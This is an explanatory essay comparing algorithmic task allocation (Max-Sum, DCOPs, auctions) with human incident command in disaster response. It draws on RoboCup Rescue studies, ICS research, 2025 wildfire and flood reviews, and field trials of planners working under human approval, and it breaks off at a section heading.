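Most proposals for disasters therefore use approximate algorithms, and many use one called Max-Sum. It maximizes utility, so a 4-minute drive counts as −4. It works on a network with a node for each variable and each function, and a link from each function to every variable it depends on. A call can't run a program, so one of the ambulances' agents must do its computing.

Every message contains one number for each value that the variable at one end of the link could take. A variable *x* sends a function *f* the sum of the latest messages it has received from its other functions:

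*q*(*x*→*f*, *v*) = Σ *r*(*g*→*x*, *v*), over all functions *g* linked to *x* except *f*.

Leaving out *f* keeps a function's own message from coming back to it as if it were new information. A function sends a variable the best total that it and its other variables could reach if the variable took the value *v*:

*r*(*f*→*x*, *v*) = max [ *f*(*v*, *y*₁, *y*₂, …) + Σ *q*(*y*ᵢ→*f*, *y*ᵢ) ], over all values of the other variables *y*₁, *y*₂, ….

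The agents repeat this until the messages stop changing or they reach a set number of rounds. They then add up each variable's incoming messages and set the variable to the value with the highest sum.

In this example, the constraint for a call depends only on whether an ambulance comes, so each message between a call and an ambulance reduces to one number, which can be read as minutes. An ambulance sends a call its drive time plus any minutes it could save the team by going to the other call instead. A call sends an ambulance its replacement time, which is the smallest number the call has received from any other ambulance. Each ambulance goes to the call where its replacement time exceeds its drive time by the most, and stays where it is if that happens at neither call.

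| Round | Ambulance | Cost sent to call 1 | Cost sent to call 2 | Replacement cost at call 1 | Replacement cost at call 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | Call 2 |
| 1 | B | 6 | 12 | 4 | 5 | Stay |
| 1 | C | 10 | 9 | 4 | 5 | Stay |
| 2 | A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 | Call 2 |
| 2 | B | 6 | 12 | 8 | 7 | Call 1 |
| 2 | C | 10 | 9 | 6 | 7 | Stay |

After round 1, A picks call 2, where it saves 9 − 5 = 4 minutes, and nobody takes call 1. In round 2, A adds those 4 minutes to its cost for call 1, which goes from 4 to 8. B is then the cheapest option at 6, so B takes call 1. A third round changes nobody's choice, and the total is 11 minutes. Each round takes twelve messages, though some stay inside one vehicle's computer. The contract net assigned both calls with nine messages in all, but its total could be 13 minutes.

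The final replacement costs for the two winners, 9 for A and 8 for B, equal their payments in the VCG auction, but nobody pays here, and the numbers only measure how hard each winner would be to replace. Prices are still useful for calculation even when agents cooperate, and *Distributed Constraint Optimization via Online Learning and Iterative Pricing* (2026) uses them that way to schedule satellites.

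Max-Sum is certain to find the optimum only if the network has no loops. The example has a loop, from A to call 1 to B to call 2 and back to A, and the algorithm still got the right answer. But on networks with loops, the messages may never settle. One remedy is damping, which averages each new message with the previous one. Another is to cut links until no loops remain, solve what is left, and calculate how far the cuts could have left the result from the optimum.

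### When the tasks keep changing

In the floods of summer 2007, the fire service in Gloucestershire, England, attended 1,800 incidents in 18 hours, nearly a quarter of its usual yearly total. Macarthur (2011), in *Multi-Agent Coordination for Dynamic Decentralised Task Allocation*, uses these floods to explain why an allocation algorithm must cope with tasks that appear and disappear. Ordinary Max-Sum has no procedure for such changes, so the agents would start again after each one.

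Ramchurn, Farinelli, Macarthur and their coauthors designed F-Max-Sum (fast Max-Sum) to avoid that. First, each message about a task covers only two states, whether the agent takes the task or not (the shortcut in the table above). Second, agents store the last messages they received. A task's function recalculates only if an incoming message differs from the last one, and an agent whose options have not changed sends nothing further. A new call therefore causes new messages and calculations only in the part of the network it affects.

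Macarthur found that F-Max-Sum reduced message size and computation by up to 99% compared with Max-Sum. A further version, which cuts links to remove loops, reached 60% to 88% of the best possible utility with a guarantee on quality. However, F-Max-Sum still has to consider every combination of agents that might do a task, or 2ⁿ combinations for *n* agents. Ten ambulances have 1,024 possible combinations, and fifty fire engines that could all go to the same fire have more than a thousand trillion.

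### Stopping at a good enough allocation

Another family of algorithms starts with an allocation and has small groups of agents improve it. An allocation is *k-optimal* if no change by *k* or fewer agents can improve it.

All six valid allocations in the example are 1-optimal, even the worst, which sends B to call 2 and C to call 1 for a total of 22 minutes. An ambulance that switches on its own always breaks a constraint by leaving a call unanswered or sending a second vehicle to one. The 2026 paper on iterative pricing describes the same limit for a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is best given the others' choices. Such an outcome may be optimal only with respect to changes by one agent.

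The 13-minute allocation, in which A takes call 1 and C takes call 2, is 2-optimal because every change by two ambulances makes it worse. Replacing A with B gives 15 minutes, exchanging A's and C's calls also gives 15, and replacing C with B gives 16. Reaching 11 requires all three to change at once, with A moving to call 2, B taking call 1 and C standing down. Of the six allocations, only the 13-minute one leaves a search by pairs stuck short of the optimum. From any of the other four, taking the best change by two ambulances each time leads to 11. Unfortunately, the 13-minute allocation is also the closest-vehicle allocation, where a dispatch system would naturally start.

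These algorithms can guarantee a minimum quality that depends on *k*. However, *Large-scale, Dynamic and Distributed Coalition Formation with Spatial and Temporal Constraints* (Capezzuto, Tarapore and Ramchurn, 2021) reports that each agent may have to communicate with every other agent, and that the time and memory needed grow exponentially. Researchers are still looking for ways to free a stuck search using fewer resources. For example, *GDBA Revisited* (2025) works on guided local search, which adds penalties when a search gets stuck.

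### Tests in simulated disasters

Most of the evidence comes from RoboCup Rescue, a simulated city in which programs control fire brigades, police patrols and ambulance teams. Researchers created it in response to the 1995 Kobe earthquake, which killed more than 6,000 people, according to *Information-Driven Team Collaboration in RoboCup Rescue* (2025).

In 2010, Ramchurn and colleagues modeled tasks from the RoboCup Rescue simulator as a distributed constraint optimization problem (DCOP) and reported that F-Max-Sum found better solutions than other decentralized algorithms. Parker, Farinelli and Gini point out in *Max-sum for allocation of changing cost tasks* that the experiments used synthetic data, not the simulator itself.

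Pujol-Gonzalez, Cerquides and colleagues (2015) used the RoboCup Rescue simulator in *Efficient Inter-Team Task Allocation in RoboCup Rescue*. They replaced each fire brigade's choice of fire with a set of yes-or-no variables, one per fire, and made the value of attending a fire depend on how many brigades go, not on which ones. Their method, *binary Max-Sum*, gives the same solutions as ordinary Max-Sum, but the time for each round no longer grows exponentially with the number of brigades.

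The main test used a map of Paris with fire brigades and police patrols but no ambulances. Rubble blocked 5% of the roads at random, and the fires spread for 25 steps before anyone could act. Each step represented a minute of real time, and the algorithms had one second per step to assign every brigade and patrol. A run ended when the fires were out or after 300 steps. Over 30 runs, binary Max-Sum lost an average of 1.13% of the city, compared with 2.94% for DSA, a simple search in which agents change tasks at random intervals to improve the result, and 5.29% for a greedy method in which each agent picked its own best target.

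With fewer responders (21 fire brigades and 10 police patrols), the absolute gap was wider. Binary Max-Sum saved 85.4% of the city, DSA 62.9% and the greedy method 54%. With only 15 brigades and 5 patrols, all three did about equally badly.

Much of the success came from the objective. When each agent went to the closest task, 49% of the city suffered damage because fire crews spent too long on old fires. The researchers' objective gives new fires a higher value, since they are more likely to spread, and even greedy agents did far better with it. The terms that connected police work to firefighting also mattered. Without them, binary Max-Sum and DSA performed about the same. With them, a patrol could go to a more distant roadblock because clearing it would let a fire engine through. DSA rarely produces such assignments because it is close to a greedy search.

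In the 2015 tests, Binary Max-Sum sent about 536,000 messages per simulated minute, roughly 4 megabytes, compared with 91,000 messages for DSA. The test software allowed far more communication than the original simulator does. Agents in the 2025 RoboCup study had only three narrow radio channels and a voice channel with a range of 30 meters and a limit of 256 bytes per message. The 2015 results are good evidence that agents can coordinate well when the network works, but they give little support to the argument that decentralized agents are best when it fails, which was one of the main reasons for using them.

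Parker and colleagues compared Max-Sum with a centralized method on fires that grow over time, running both five times on each of ten city layouts. The centralized method lost less of the city on seven layouts. It lost about 38% of the city on average, compared with 43% for Max-Sum. The difference was not statistically significant, but ten layouts are too few to rule out a real one. Max-Sum also tended to redirect fire engines whenever a few buildings unexpectedly caught fire or went out, so crews lost time on the road. Repeated auctions had the same problem when resources were scarce.

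Capezzuto and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using 347,588 tasks built from London Fire Brigade records for 2009 to 2020. They simulated up to 150 fire engines with up to 3,000 tasks at once. They tested their own simpler algorithm, D-CTS, and left out F-Max-Sum and binary Max-Sum because those may not converge and can't be stopped early with a usable answer. In D-CTS, each free engine signs up for a close and urgent task, and each task then gets the smallest team that can finish it by its deadline. An engine finishes one task before it starts another, so it doesn't turn round halfway.

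D-CTS completed a median of 3.79% more tasks than an improved form of DSA, though the confidence interval was very wide. It sent about 1/42 as many messages and took about half a second of computing time, compared with seven seconds for DSA. The incidents and fire stations were real, but the researchers drew the workloads and each team's performance from random distributions, and they didn't compare the result with what London's dispatchers did. D-CTS is also greedy, so in the ambulance example, if both calls had the same deadline, it would send A to call 1 and C to call 2 for 13 minutes.

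Okado, Sakai and colleagues (2021), in *RoboCupRescue 2021 TDP Agent Simulation AIT-Rescue (Japan)*, report that their Fast Max-Sum agents beat the team's earlier agents, which had won a Japanese competition in 2020, but a rule change then forced the team to adopt a new strategy. In the 2025 study, agents announce trapped civilians and blocked roads by voice, and the police schedule their work accordingly, without a DCOP algorithm. These agents scored 12% to 48% higher than the simulator's default agents in small tests with one or two agents of each type, nine civilians and no fires.

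*Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (2026) points out that choosing the best solution at each moment may not produce the best solution over time, because the agents don't know which tasks will come next. Its method for finding the true optimum requires complete knowledge of the future. Ambulance services have the same problem when call 2 comes in after ambulance A has left for call 1, and better message passing doesn't solve it.

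### Agreeing on the objective

Critics object that agents can optimize a shared objective only if their owners have agreed on one. Fioretto and colleagues describe full cooperation as by far the most common assumption in the field, and say researchers have made only modest efforts to model anything else. In the Paris experiment, the researchers divided every police value by 1,000 so that firefighting would count for more. That was reasonable in a simulation where they controlled both services, but a real police force has other duties and might not accept it.

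Suppose call 1 is in one ambulance trust's area and call 2 is in another's. The first trust wants a minute at call 1 to count three times as much as a minute at call 2, and the second wants them to count equally. The closest-vehicle allocation is better only if a minute at call 1 counts more than twice as much as a minute at call 2, so the trusts want different allocations. Exchanging more messages won't settle this, because they disagree about the objective.

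A trust could also accept the objective and then misreport its costs. If A's agent adds 5 minutes to both of its drive times, the best allocation appears to send B to call 1 and C to call 2, for a total of 15 minutes. A stays free for its own trust's patients, and the patients in the example wait a total of 4 minutes longer than necessary. In the VCG auction, A's owner would lose money by doing this, but a DCOP has no payments to discourage it.

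Supporters can reply that every way of allocating help depends on priorities, including a commander's judgment. With a DCOP, people at least have to write their priorities down, and agencies can argue about the numbers before an earthquake instead of during one. A written objective may also help someone who later contests a decision. The agreement between agencies can be fairly narrow, too. In the Paris experiment, each service had its own model, and the two models shared only one variable per roadblock, which showed whether the police planned to clear it. Fire brigades didn't need to know how the police valued their other work. Adding the two models together still required a common scale, which included the factor of one thousandth.

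In a variant called the *asymmetric* DCOP, agents can bear different costs from the same joint decision. The goal is still to minimize the sum of those costs, so the model represents the agencies' different interests but doesn't determine how much each should count. Fioretto and colleagues report that most existing approximate algorithms for ordinary DCOPs can't solve asymmetric ones effectively.

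The case for distributed optimization is therefore strongest for a single service, or for agencies that have already agreed on weights and have reason to trust each other's reports. If the agencies have not agreed on weights, someone with authority over all of them has to set the weights.

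## The case for human command

In an American disaster, an incident commander usually has the authority to set priorities for several agencies. The commander works within the Incident Command System (ICS), a standard way of organizing everyone who responds to an emergency.

### How incident command allocates help

ICS is part of a wider US framework, the National Incident Management System (NIMS). *NIMS Management Characteristics*, a lesson from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, covers fourteen principles, a few of which determine who sends which crew where. Every incident has a single commander or, if several agencies are legally responsible for it, a *unified command*, in which the agencies' commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan. *Unity of command* means that each responder takes orders from only one supervisor. *Span of control* is the number of people a supervisor directs,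 and the usual guideline is five.

With a span of control of five, 125 crews need 25 crew supervisors, five people above those, and one commander. That makes 155 reporting links, compared with 7,750 if every crew dealt directly with every other. The commander hears from only five people. But a crew's report passes through two people before reaching the commander, and each may shorten it, so the hierarchy loses local detail much as Hayek thought statistics did.

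The first qualified officer on the scene takes command and may later brief a more senior officer and hand over. The commander sets objectives, such as keeping a fire north of the river until midnight. The operations chief turns these into assignments and lists what each one requires, what is already there and what is missing. Logistics staff order whatever is missing. In the wildfire service, requests that a local dispatch center can't fill go to a regional center and then a national one. Planning staff write the assignments into an *incident action plan*, which the commander approves. The plan covers one *operational period*, often 12 or 24 hours, and then the cycle repeats.

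Between plans, supervisors move crews within their own sectors. If several incidents need the same crews, a group of senior agency officials ranks the incidents. Nobody calculates the best allocation at any stage. The system relies on people who each understand a small part of the problem and can ask for more help.

California firefighters developed ICS in the 1970s, through a program called FIRESCOPE, to meet two conflicting needs. A major fire takes more skills than any one organization has, which calls for a network, but it also takes fast, decisive coordination, which calls for a hierarchy. Fire services later adopted the system for other hazards. According to FEMA's *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*, the agency published the first NIMS document in 2004, and the framework applies to everything from traffic accidents to major disasters. A 2003 presidential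 directive required federal agencies to use NIMS and made state and local preparedness grants depend on it. Urgent Communications' *Don’t wait for Armageddon* recounts that the 9/11 Commission also wanted to tie homeland security funding to the use of ICS, but asks why responders don't use NIMS more often.

### Why organizations give orders instead of bargaining

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why so much production happens inside firms, under managers' orders, if prices coordinate it so well. He answered that using prices has a cost, because buyers have to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employee instead signs one contract and agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. By this reasoning, a firm should grow until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as buying it on the market.

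In *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975), Oliver Williamson built on this to argue that bargaining goes badly when nobody can foresee everything a contract should cover, the parties may exploit the gaps, and few alternative suppliers remain. A collapsed building meets all three conditions. Before an earthquake, a city may be able to choose among a dozen crane companies. Afterward, if only one crane is at the rubble and the next is two hours away, its owner can set the price. Ambulance A was in the same position in the VCG auction when C was off duty. A commander whose city hired the crane in advance can order the next lift without bargaining. US states that lend each other crews similarly settle reimbursement and liability before any disaster, through a mutual aid compact.

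Williamson returned to Hayek's argument in *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991). He accepted that prices work well when each party can respond to a change on its own, but thought authority worked better when the responses had to fit together. Cutting the ambulances' time from 13 minutes to 11, for example, means changing all three at once, which a dispatcher can order in one radio message.

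These arguments support authority better than they support *human* authority. Coase was describing the costs of bargaining between people, whereas the contract net needs only nine short messages to assign both calls. He also accepted that an invention like the telephone might shrink firms if it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of management. And a central program with the power to direct all three ambulances would avoid bargaining just as a dispatcher does.

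Williamson's theory also creates a problem for unified command, which requires mutual consent. He thought frequent disturbances harm such arrangements most, since no party can adjust alone or order the others to adjust. His theory therefore favors a single commander, but appointing one may be impossible when a city, a state and a federal agency each have legal duties at the same site.

### What a commander can change

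A better argument for human command is that people can change the problem. Suppose call 1 is a cardiac arrest and call 2 a broken wrist, and a police officer is already with the second patient. The dispatcher can ask the officer to drive that patient to hospital. Ambulance A reaches call 1 in 4 minutes, and B and C stay free for the next emergency. None of the six allocations in the example includes this option. A programmer could add police cars to the list of vehicles, but nobody can list in advance every neighbor with a truck who might help.

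Commanders can also change the goal. A wildfire crew may switch from protecting houses to evacuating people because the wind has turned and the houses are no longer worth the risk. An optimizer would keep finding good ways to protect houses until someone changed its objective. Changing it is an act of command, so an institution that hands over only the computing step still needs someone with the time and authority to do so.

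A commander may know things that no database records, for example that the neighboring chief's crews have been awake for thirty hours and that the chief won't admit it. An agent built on a large language model could pick up some of this, but only if someone has written it down or said it over a channel the agent monitors.

Conflicts between agencies are another reason to want a commander. When two ambulance trusts disagree about how much a minute at call 1 should count, a regional commander with power over both can settle the question and give a reason. Two commanders in a unified command would have to talk until they agreed, though they would be working on a single plan.

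Finally, a commander can answer for the decision. The director of FEMA resigned two weeks after Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. The chief executive of London's ambulance service also resigned after the computer failure of 1992, so automation doesn't remove responsibility at the top. But in an automated system there may be nobody who chose to send a particular ambulance to a particular street and can explain why, whatever the law says about liability.

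### How the system bends under pressure

In *The Incident Command System*, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001) studied how one fire department used ICS, a hierarchy with forms and written plans, and concluded that it was both bureaucratic and remarkably flexible.

Part of the flexibility came from the structure. Officers added positions as an incident grew and dropped them as it shrank, and people switched roles when the work required it. Decisions could move to whoever had the relevant expertise, even someone junior, while formal rank stayed the same. If an approach was failing, the commander could pull everyone back and start again with another.

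The department also let crews improvise by using tools in unplanned ways and departing from standard routines, provided they served the commander's objectives and did not endanger others. This succeeded only because officers worked to build a shared picture of the incident and keep it up to date. For example, a crew that decides on its own to cut a hole in a roof needs to know who is underneath.

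This evidence comes from a single department, whose members had trained together and fought many fires. Bigley and Roberts studied why an already reliable organization was reliable, and did not compare its results with those of departments organized differently. The study shows that ICS can adapt, but not how often it does so when strangers from twenty agencies meet for the first time.

### The critics in disaster research

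Researchers have debated for decades whether to centralize command in emergencies. Groenendaal et al. describe two camps. One wants a temporary hierarchy with central authority over independent organizations, while the other wants decentralized decisions that rely on the cooperation and initiative of front-line responders.

Russell Dynes and E. L. Quarantelli, sociologists who helped found the Disaster Research Center, are the best-known members of the second camp. In *Community emergency planning* (1994), Dynes traced the command model to military planning for enemy attack. Planners carried over the assumption that emergencies produce social chaos that only command and control can fix. Dynes thought this assumption was wrong about how people behave and therefore a harmful basis for planning.

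Field studies by the center and others support much of this. Widespread panic is rare, and most people act sensibly and help those around them. Neighbors and relatives usually start the rescue before any official arrives. By the usual estimate, they freed about three quarters of the trapped people rescued after the 1995 Kobe earthquake. Established organizations take on unfamiliar work, and new groups form outside any plan, such as volunteers who set up a kitchen or a boat rescue. Disaster researchers call this *emergence*. A commander who treats these groups as disorder may turn away much of the available help.

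Dynes proposed replacing chaos, command and control with continuity, coordination and cooperation. He thought planners should assume that families, firms and public bodies will keep working much as they did before, and should help them solve problems together. His model treats these groups as resources for the response, while the military model tends to treat them as problems.

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), Buck, Trainor and Aguirre tested a related criticism against nine disasters to which FEMA had sent its urban search and rescue teams. They found that ICS worked best when its users already formed a community, the demands were routine for them, and few new groups or practices emerged during the response. They considered it a partial solution that helped organizations coordinate some of their work, and doubted that it created a single bureaucracy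 that could run any disaster. By contrast, StatPearls, a medical reference work, describes the system as easily scalable to an event of any size. The nine cases count against that claim, because a larger disaster usually brings in more strangers and more unfamiliar work, as well as more crews.

The department that Bigley and Roberts studied meets Buck and colleagues' conditions almost exactly, so the two papers conflict less than their tones suggest. Firefighters who know one another and fight fires for a living can make incident command flexible. Buck and colleagues concluded that the federal effort to get the same result by requiring ICS everywhere would probably not succeed as intended. All nine disasters they studied involved the same specialist teams, so their findings are weak evidence of how ICS would work in, for example, a slow flood across a rural region.

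*The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* instead traces the problems to later revisions, which simplified the original FIRESCOPE design in several important areas and let critical management functions atrophy. If that is right, some of the recorded failures came from a weakened version of the system.

### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina, which flooded most of New Orleans in August 2005, is the standard example of command failure. Moynihan, in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, concluded that responders had not used the Incident Command System (ICS) successfully, although it had a good record in emergencies such as forest fires. White House and congressional investigators described rescue agencies working in parallel without a common command. Some teams searched the same places while people elsewhere waited, and helicopters left survivors at collection points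 without food or water. The National Guard answered to Louisiana's governor and the active-duty troops to the president, so no single person could direct both.

A contract net would have sent only one team to each roof, which makes Katrina one of the better cases for a mechanism. But it would have needed working communications and a single list of tasks, and New Orleans had neither. It would also have needed someone to decide which agencies had to obey the awards.

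Moynihan points out that none of the official reviews questioned the basic wisdom of ICS. Defenders can take this as support for the system, because the reviewers blamed how officials had used it. A skeptic may worry that if ICS gets credit for every success and every failure is blamed on misuse, no disaster could ever count as evidence against it.

*Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* reports that state and federal officials there used unified command successfully in the same storm. The article says authority, co-location, parity and a common understanding should decide who belongs in a unified command. The Mississippi team also extended joint decision-making down the chain, with state and federal officials working in pairs below the top level. This was a real change to ICS, and it suggests one way around the problem of mutual consent, because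 many small disagreements never have to reach the commanders. William Carwile, who wrote the article, led the federal side of that response, so this is a participant's judgment. Mississippi also didn't have a flooded major city to evacuate.

### An alternative made of people

Dynes and Quarantelli favor decentralized decisions, but by people who improvise together, and their evidence consists of neighbors, volunteers and officials who did so. None of their cases compared a commander with an algorithm, so evidence that command works badly in some disasters does not show that auctions or distributed optimization would work better in them.

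Some of the criticism applies more strongly to mechanisms. Auctions and distributed optimization both need a list of every agent and task, but emergence means that unlisted groups and tasks keep appearing. Volunteers with a fishing boat, for example, have no agent to bid for them. A commander who meets them on the quay can give them a street to search, and under Dynes's model they could arrange the search with the fire crew beside them.

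The critics' fieldwork supports the case for mechanisms in one respect. It shows that useful local knowledge is widely spread and that a central command often misses it, as Hayek also argued. Simple software that let volunteer groups register a boat and receive requests might capture some of that knowledge. It would still depend on people's willingness to cooperate, and it would fall far short of handing over the allocation. How teams of people perform against market agents on the same task is a separate question that needs direct comparisons.

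### Command failures in 2025

Recent reviews weaken the case for human command. The most detailed is the Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026). Lightning started the fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon on July 4, 2025. Two days later the park's superintendent, who was responsible for decisions about the fire, chose to confine it within a perimeter and let it burn there. Officials reaffirmed that strategy on July 9 and July 11 without documenting any reassessment, while the fire crossed a road they had designated as a control line. An assessment on July 11 suggested that the fire had exceeded local capacity, but the park kept managing it as a mid-level incident until early on July 14. By then the fire had destroyed the historic Grand Canyon Lodge and many other buildings. Suppression cost about $141 million.

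Bryan (2026), in *Federal review faults leadership failures in Grand Canyon fire that destroyed lodge*, reported for the Associated Press that a breakdown in communication delayed the use of fire retardant for days, and that the decision to use it came only after the lodge had burned. The park service first blamed an extreme shift in the wind. The reviewers accepted that drought and fire behavior contributed, but concluded that the most important causes were failures of leadership, preparedness and coordination.

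The people in charge had the power to change the goal and did not use it in time, which weakens the case for command where it should be strongest. This is hardly evidence for auctions, though, because nobody ordered enough of the other crews available in the region, and an algorithm can't award a task that nobody has announced. The buildings on the North Rim were also not fully inside the planning area, so an optimizer that took its objective from the same plan would probably have undervalued them too. A much simpler rule might have helped, such as automatically ordering a larger management team once an assessment shows that a fire exceeds local capacity.

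Unclear rules about who was in command were part of the problem in Los Angeles during the Eaton and Palisades fires of January 2025, which killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), which Los Angeles County commissioned, found contradictory policies on who could decide to issue evacuation warnings and orders. It found no single point of failure. The sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies, the county's emergency management office had 37 full-time employees, and agencies in the unified command lacked consistent access to the same technology. Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reported that the result was delayed warnings while flames were already consuming neighborhoods. Hall (2026), in *Santa Monica Fire Response Report Flags Leadership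 Gaps*, reported that neighboring Santa Monica's own review found effective coordination during the Palisades fire but made 36 recommendations that covered governance and staffing gaps.

The flood that killed 25 campers and two counselors at Camp Mystic in Texas on July 4, 2025 shows the danger of having almost no command structure. According to Nogueras Ramos (2026), in *Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report*, state investigators found that the camp had no written emergency plans that met state requirements and had not assigned staff any evacuation duties. The camp's director was probably the only person there watching the weather, and counselors could not reach the owners during the flood. A private camp is not an emergency service, and nobody there was using ICS. But the findings support the basic elements of ICS, a written plan and assigned roles that still work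 when the person in charge cannot be reached.

Defenders and critics of ICS agree that it depends on training, which governments don't always require. *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven't addressed training* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that the state's emergency management chief had repeatedly asked for a minimum standard for local emergency coordinators, but that a bill proposed after the flood failed. Commanders also need to recognize early that an incident is no longer routine, which the officials at the Grand Canyon did not do. *What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different?* (Roberts, 2026), a RAND report, offers eight factors and diagnostic questions to help emergency managers spot a potential catastrophe sooner.

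The reviews also complicate the claim that command leaves someone answerable. The Department of the Interior's team chose not to attribute fault to individual employees. McChrystal Group stated that its review was neither an investigation nor a determination of legal liability. The Los Angeles Fire Department reviewed its own response, and a columnist for FireRescue1, a trade publication, called the handling of that review a "debacle." Leaving blame out of a review makes sense because people tend to speak more openly when their jobs are not at stake, but a commander who could in principle answer for a decision may then never have to do so.

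At the Grand Canyon, reviewers could at least reconstruct who had chosen what, because federal policy requires officials to record their strategy in a shared decision support system. The entries for July 6, 9 and 11 all list the same strategy, with no sign that anyone had reconsidered it.

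## The case for a mechanism that works under human command

The automatic rule that might have helped at the Grand Canyon would have left every other decision with the people in charge. Supporters of a mechanism under human command would divide emergency allocation similarly. People would set the objective and keep the power to override, while agents would supply the information and compute the allocation.

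In the running example, software would find the 11-minute allocation, and a dispatcher could still overrule it if, for example, a police officer could drive one of the patients to hospital.

Auctions need little change to work under human command. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) classifies the contract net as centralized control because the manager awards the contract. A person can act as the manager or supervise a program that does.

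### Who acts when the person is silent

An institution can keep the override in several ways, and the main difference between them is what happens when the person does nothing.

| Design | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts, changes or rejects each recommendation | No vehicle moves |
| Veto | Can cancel an allocation before a deadline | The allocation takes effect at the deadline |
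| Limits | Sets limits beforehand and decides any case outside them | Inside the limits, the vehicle leaves at once. Outside them, it waits, unless the rules include a fallback |

London's dispatchers worked under an approval design in 2016. The English specification for automatic dispatch is closer to a limits design, because people chose in advance which call categories it covers.

Suppose five ambulance allocations reach a dispatcher at once and each takes 20 seconds to check. If the dispatcher must approve each one, the fifth ambulance leaves after 100 seconds. If each ambulance leaves after 30 seconds unless the dispatcher vetoes it, the dispatcher finishes only one check in time and the other four ambulances leave unchecked.

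A service could avoid the wait by letting vehicles leave immediately and recalling them after a veto. If the mechanism sends A to call 2, and a minute later the dispatcher decides A should have gone to call 1, A may need a minute to get back to its starting point and four more to reach call 1. It would then arrive after 6 minutes instead of 4.

Limits reduce the number of cases a person has to look at. If the mechanism may send any ambulance that is at most 8 minutes away, it can carry out the 11-minute allocation at once, because the drives take 6 and 5 minutes. If A is off duty, the best allocation sends B to call 1 and C to call 2. B leaves immediately, but C's drive takes 9 minutes, so call 2 waits for the dispatcher. If the dispatcher is too busy to answer, nobody goes to call 2. Whoever sets the limits should also decide what happens after, say, 30 seconds without an answer.

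### Field trials in a simulated disaster

British researchers have tested several of these arrangements. Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues describe a prototype called HAC-ER in *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives*. HAC-ER supports several stages of a disaster response. It filters reports from the public, helps operators allocate drones, plans tasks for responders on the ground, and tracks the source of each piece of information. The detailed measurements come from tests of its individual parts.

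*A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (Ramchurn et al., 2015) was a laboratory study with 40 participants. It compared drone allocation by hand with allocation shared between a person and a coordination algorithm. Sharing the job lowered the participants' workload and improved their performance when the plan had to change.

The other tests used AtomicOrchid, an outdoor game on a university campus. In *Human–agent collaboration for disaster response*, Ramchurn et al. report three sessions with 24 participants in all, most of them students. In each session, eight players with smartphones had 30 minutes to carry targets to safety before an imaginary radioactive cloud covered the area. Every target needed two players with particular roles, such as a medic and a firefighter for an injured person. Only headquarters could see the whole cloud.

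A planning program chose who should team up and which target they should fetch. It estimated the value of each possible pair for each target by simulating the outcome, and picked the best combination in which nobody had two tasks. If a player rejected a task, the program barred that player from that target and planned again. Because this was a central planner without bids, the trials show how people and a planner share decisions but provide no evidence about auctions. Rejections still let players pass on local knowledge, since a player could be tired or find the way blocked without the program detecting it.

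| Arrangement | Sessions | Targets saved | Instructions sent | Instructions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters plans alone | 1 | 8 of 16 | 43 | 2 |
| Planner instructs players, headquarters watches | 2 | 23 of 32 | 51 | 21 |
| Planner proposes, headquarters approves | 2 | 28 of 40 | 39 | 28 |

Without the planner, players mostly organized themselves and made six of the eight rescues without instructions from headquarters. They also ended the game in worse health, averaging 40 out of 100, compared with 91 and 72 in the two sessions with the planner. Headquarters staff said they had been overloaded. With the planner, they used most of their messages to steer players around the cloud. However, one session without the planner is a very weak baseline, and a member of the research team ran headquarters in every session.

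In the sessions where headquarters only watched, players accepted 24 of the 51 instructions and rejected 11. The rest got no answer or an answer from only one of the two players. All the rejected instructions would have split an existing team or paired players who were far apart. Proposed partners were on average 12 meters apart in accepted instructions and 86 meters apart in rejected ones.

*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2016) examines the same sessions more closely. Players followed 21 of the 23 instructions that kept a team together, half of those that required a new partner after a finished task, and 22% of those that interrupted a task. The planner's objective included keeping travel short but not the disruption caused by breaking up a team, and players lost time arguing about whether to obey. Many of the rejections therefore look like reasonable corrections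 to an incomplete objective.

Headquarters had little real power in these sessions, because it could only send text messages. Players carried out 5 of its 16 instructions about tasks. At least one of its interventions was right. The planner had treated a target as lost because it underestimated how fast the players could run, but the players saved the target after headquarters told them to go.

Fischer and colleagues then tested an approval design. Headquarters changed 11 of the planner's 45 proposals (24%), approved the rest, and added five of its own. Players accepted 77% of the instructions they received, up from 47%. The share of targets saved was about the same, at 70% compared with 72%. But there were more targets this time, and players saved 14 per session instead of 11 or 12, which may be a modest improvement. Fischer and colleagues caution that this test also used a new interface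 and different groups of players, which could explain some of the difference.

The changes headquarters made had mixed results. In one case, a pair were already on their way to a target, but they had not both pressed "accept," so the planner proposed a new one. Headquarters saw on the map where they were heading and kept them on their task. In another case, a coordinator replaced three of the planner's four opening targets with ones close to the cloud. Only one of the three rescues succeeded, and two players "died."

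*Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, by Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues, describes a planner that prepares for refusals by working out alternatives in advance instead of starting again after each rejection. In the ambulance example, if A refuses call 2 or B refuses call 1, the best remaining allocation takes 13 minutes, so one stored alternative covers both cases. But if A and C both refuse call 2, the best total is 16 minutes, and if B refuses it too, nobody goes to that call. Wu and colleagues saw the same danger in AtomicOrchid and suggested that a person discourage players from rejecting tasks too often.

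### One operator and 174 vehicles

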